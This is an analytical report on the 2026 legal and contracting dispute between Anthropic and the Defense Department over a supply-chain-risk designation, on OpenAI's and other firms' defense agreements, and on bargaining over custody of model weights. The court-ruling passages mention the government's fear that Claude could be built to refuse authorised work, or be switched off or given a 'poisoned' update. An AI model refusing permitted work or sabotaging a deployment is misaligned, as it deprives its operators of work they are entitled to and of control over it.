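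Anthropic filed its complaint in San Francisco on March 9. The March 26 injunction restored the situation before Trump's order but still allowed the department to stop using Claude by ordinary lawful means. The D.C. Circuit's April 8 order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), concerned only the other statute. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the department obtains vital AI during a war.

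In August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, so a company's open insistence on a contract term does not meet the definition. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, and argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" update. Lin answered that the department tests every new model and decides when to deploy it. The government admitted that Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic had no statutory basis.

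The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority found the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that its motives did not matter under this statute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

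That reasoning could apply to almost any technology supplier. The law firm asks whether a cloud company becomes a supply-chain risk by warning that it will cut off a customer who does not pay. Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked for a rehearing on October 13, saying the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

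On November 18, the government opposed Anthropic's bid for a rehearing (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant rehearings, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks one is likely here because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

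The surviving designation has limited effects. Defense contractors may have to report where they use Anthropic's products, and stop using them on the department's work if the department tells them to. The designation does not bar civilian agencies from buying Claude, and GSA agreed on a new discount with Anthropic in October. Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities" or supply-chain work.

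The department removed Anthropic as a supplier when the company would not accept its terms, but this took months and the department lost one of the two court cases. Anthropic kept its prohibitions but gave up most of its defense business, and investors still bought $81.3 billion of its shares. A smaller developer, or one that earned most of its revenue from defense contractors, could hardly have afforded to refuse.

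### OpenAI and the eight companies of May

OpenAI signed its classified-network amendment on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Two of OpenAI's three red lines, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, are close to Anthropic's prohibitions, but OpenAI received a contract while Anthropic received a designation.

OpenAI's approach to the negotiation probably explains part of the difference. It accepted the department's wording on lawful purposes and placed its own limits alongside that wording. It also says it does not want to overrule the military. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's July statement that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone".

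Another possibility is that OpenAI's limits restrain the department less than Anthropic's would have. Amodei thought so, and in a leaked internal memo he called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". But he was describing a competitor that had just taken his customer, and the full contract is still unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell how much the department gave up.

On March 2, three days after signing the deal, OpenAI added to its public account that the department's intelligence agencies were excluded. Few suppliers can narrow a defense contract, or even its public description, so soon after signing. The department had just ordered the removal of the model its classified networks relied on, so OpenAI probably had more bargaining power that week than in January.

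By May 1 the department had far more suppliers to choose from. Eight companies had signed agreements for what it called "lawful operational use". The department reportedly promised to follow its own existing policies, which would require little change on its part. Each additional supplier makes it easier for the department to refuse any one company's demands. Two of the eight, Nvidia and Reflection, favour open models and so have less reason to bargain over the copying of model weights.

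A developer can regain bargaining power by releasing a product that its competitors cannot match. In April, weeks after the designation, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. News reports cited in the August ruling said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. On December 1, *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), from the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, reported that a newer version was available on Amazon's cloud region for the US government. Public-sector security teams can use it only after passing Anthropic's verification programme.

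### Whether anyone fought over the weights

The August ruling contains the most detailed public account of the Anthropic talks. It mentions no disagreement about who would hold the weights, who could inspect the servers or who would pay if someone copied the model. Press accounts of the OpenAI deal and the May agreements don't mention a dispute over those terms either. According to the complaint, the Anthropic talks broke down over the two prohibitions on use.

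The parties may have discussed custody of the weights privately, or agreed on it without difficulty. The government filed Amodei and Michael's emails, which include exchanges over contract wording, on the court's public docket, so a researcher could check whether the drafts dealt with custody. Anthropic's contracts with Palantir and the cloud companies are more likely to contain such terms, but they are not public.

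The argument over whether Anthropic could switch Claude off came closest to addressing who has custody of the weights. Proving that it had no access to the model after delivery helped Anthropic's case in San Francisco. But that lack of access is bad for the security of the weights, because a developer that cannot reach its model also cannot see who copies it.

The D.C. Circuit's decision makes the problem harder, because if the power to control a product can count as a supply-chain risk, a developer that asks for a remote shut-off, or for its own monitoring software on a classified server, gives officials a reason to exclude it. Requests for information, such as a yearly count of copies of the weights by an inspector general or notice of a break-in, should be safer because the information would not let the developer interfere. No court has yet applied the statute to a custody clause, so this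 is only a reasonable guess about how officials would react.

#### Who would gain from raising the subject

Developers with secret weights, Anthropic in particular, would gain the most from contract terms that protect those weights. Anthropic's models were on networks it could not see, controlled by a customer that had called it hostile. According to Lin, the chief information officer told offices in a memorandum to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. She does not mention any duty to prove that they had destroyed every copy of the weights, including backups. A certificate of destruction would have been a modest request during a six-month phase-out, when the department still needed the company's help.

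The department would gain less from custody terms, because most of them would give it new duties. It is interested in the developer's security, because a theft there could put a model the military uses in an adversary's hands. It has less reason to discuss the security of its own sites. A cloud host would also prefer to avoid the subject, because it would probably have to carry out whatever the others agreed to.

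Developers also have reasons not to raise the question of liability for stolen weights. A contract gives them immediate access to classified customers, while theft is an uncertain future loss. A company that questions the military's security may look distrustful, and in 2026 the department treated a breakdown of trust as grounds for exclusion. Competitors that don't raise the issue would look easier to work with.

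The burden a term places on the government matters as much as the developer's bargaining power. A developer with a scarce product could plausibly get notice of a break-in, a limit on stored copies and certified destruction, because these terms burden the government little and don't restrict what a commander may do with the model. Classification makes it harder for the developer to get inspections by its own staff. Even the strongest developer cannot get an open-ended indemnity unless the government uses one of the special statutes.

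A developer can also protect its weights by refusing to hand over a copy. This requires no indemnity and little cooperation from the government, and public statements by OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that both already do it in their defense work. The developer loses this leverage when the customer insists on running the model at its own site, as Los Alamos did. In that case, the developer is best placed to ask for custody terms before delivery, because afterwards it can offer only its next model in exchange.

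### What the industry won from GSA

The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because it needed only a few willing developers. GSA was in a weaker position because its AI clause would have applied to a great many sellers, and agencies would have lost suppliers if those sellers had refused to sign. Industry objected to the March draft, and by June, without any company having to refuse a contract publicly, GSA had dropped the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals, which were close to the terms Anthropic had fought over with the Pentagon.

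Industry comments may not have been the only cause. Between the two drafts, a federal court blocked the government's measures against Anthropic in a case where GSA was a defendant. Officials may have decided that a clause so similar to the Pentagon's demand would lead to another lawsuit.

Collective action had less effect in the courts. In April the Industry Trade Associations (2026) filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and by October the company had 15 supporting briefs from outside groups. Lin quoted the associations' account of terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. The D.C. Circuit's majority still upheld the designation. CCIA, a trade association of computer and communications companies, criticised the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for creating uncertainty for contractors.

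The concessions in the June draft mostly reduce sellers' duties, and none requires an agency to protect a developer's weights. No trade group is known to have asked for such a requirement. Many of these groups' members resell other companies' models or build services on them, so they have no weights of their own to protect.

The developers that do have weights could still negotiate through a trade association, as OpenAI could through the Business Software Alliance. If an association asked for a standard clause on agency custody, the request would not make any single company look distrustful, and the government could not easily respond by turning to a competitor.
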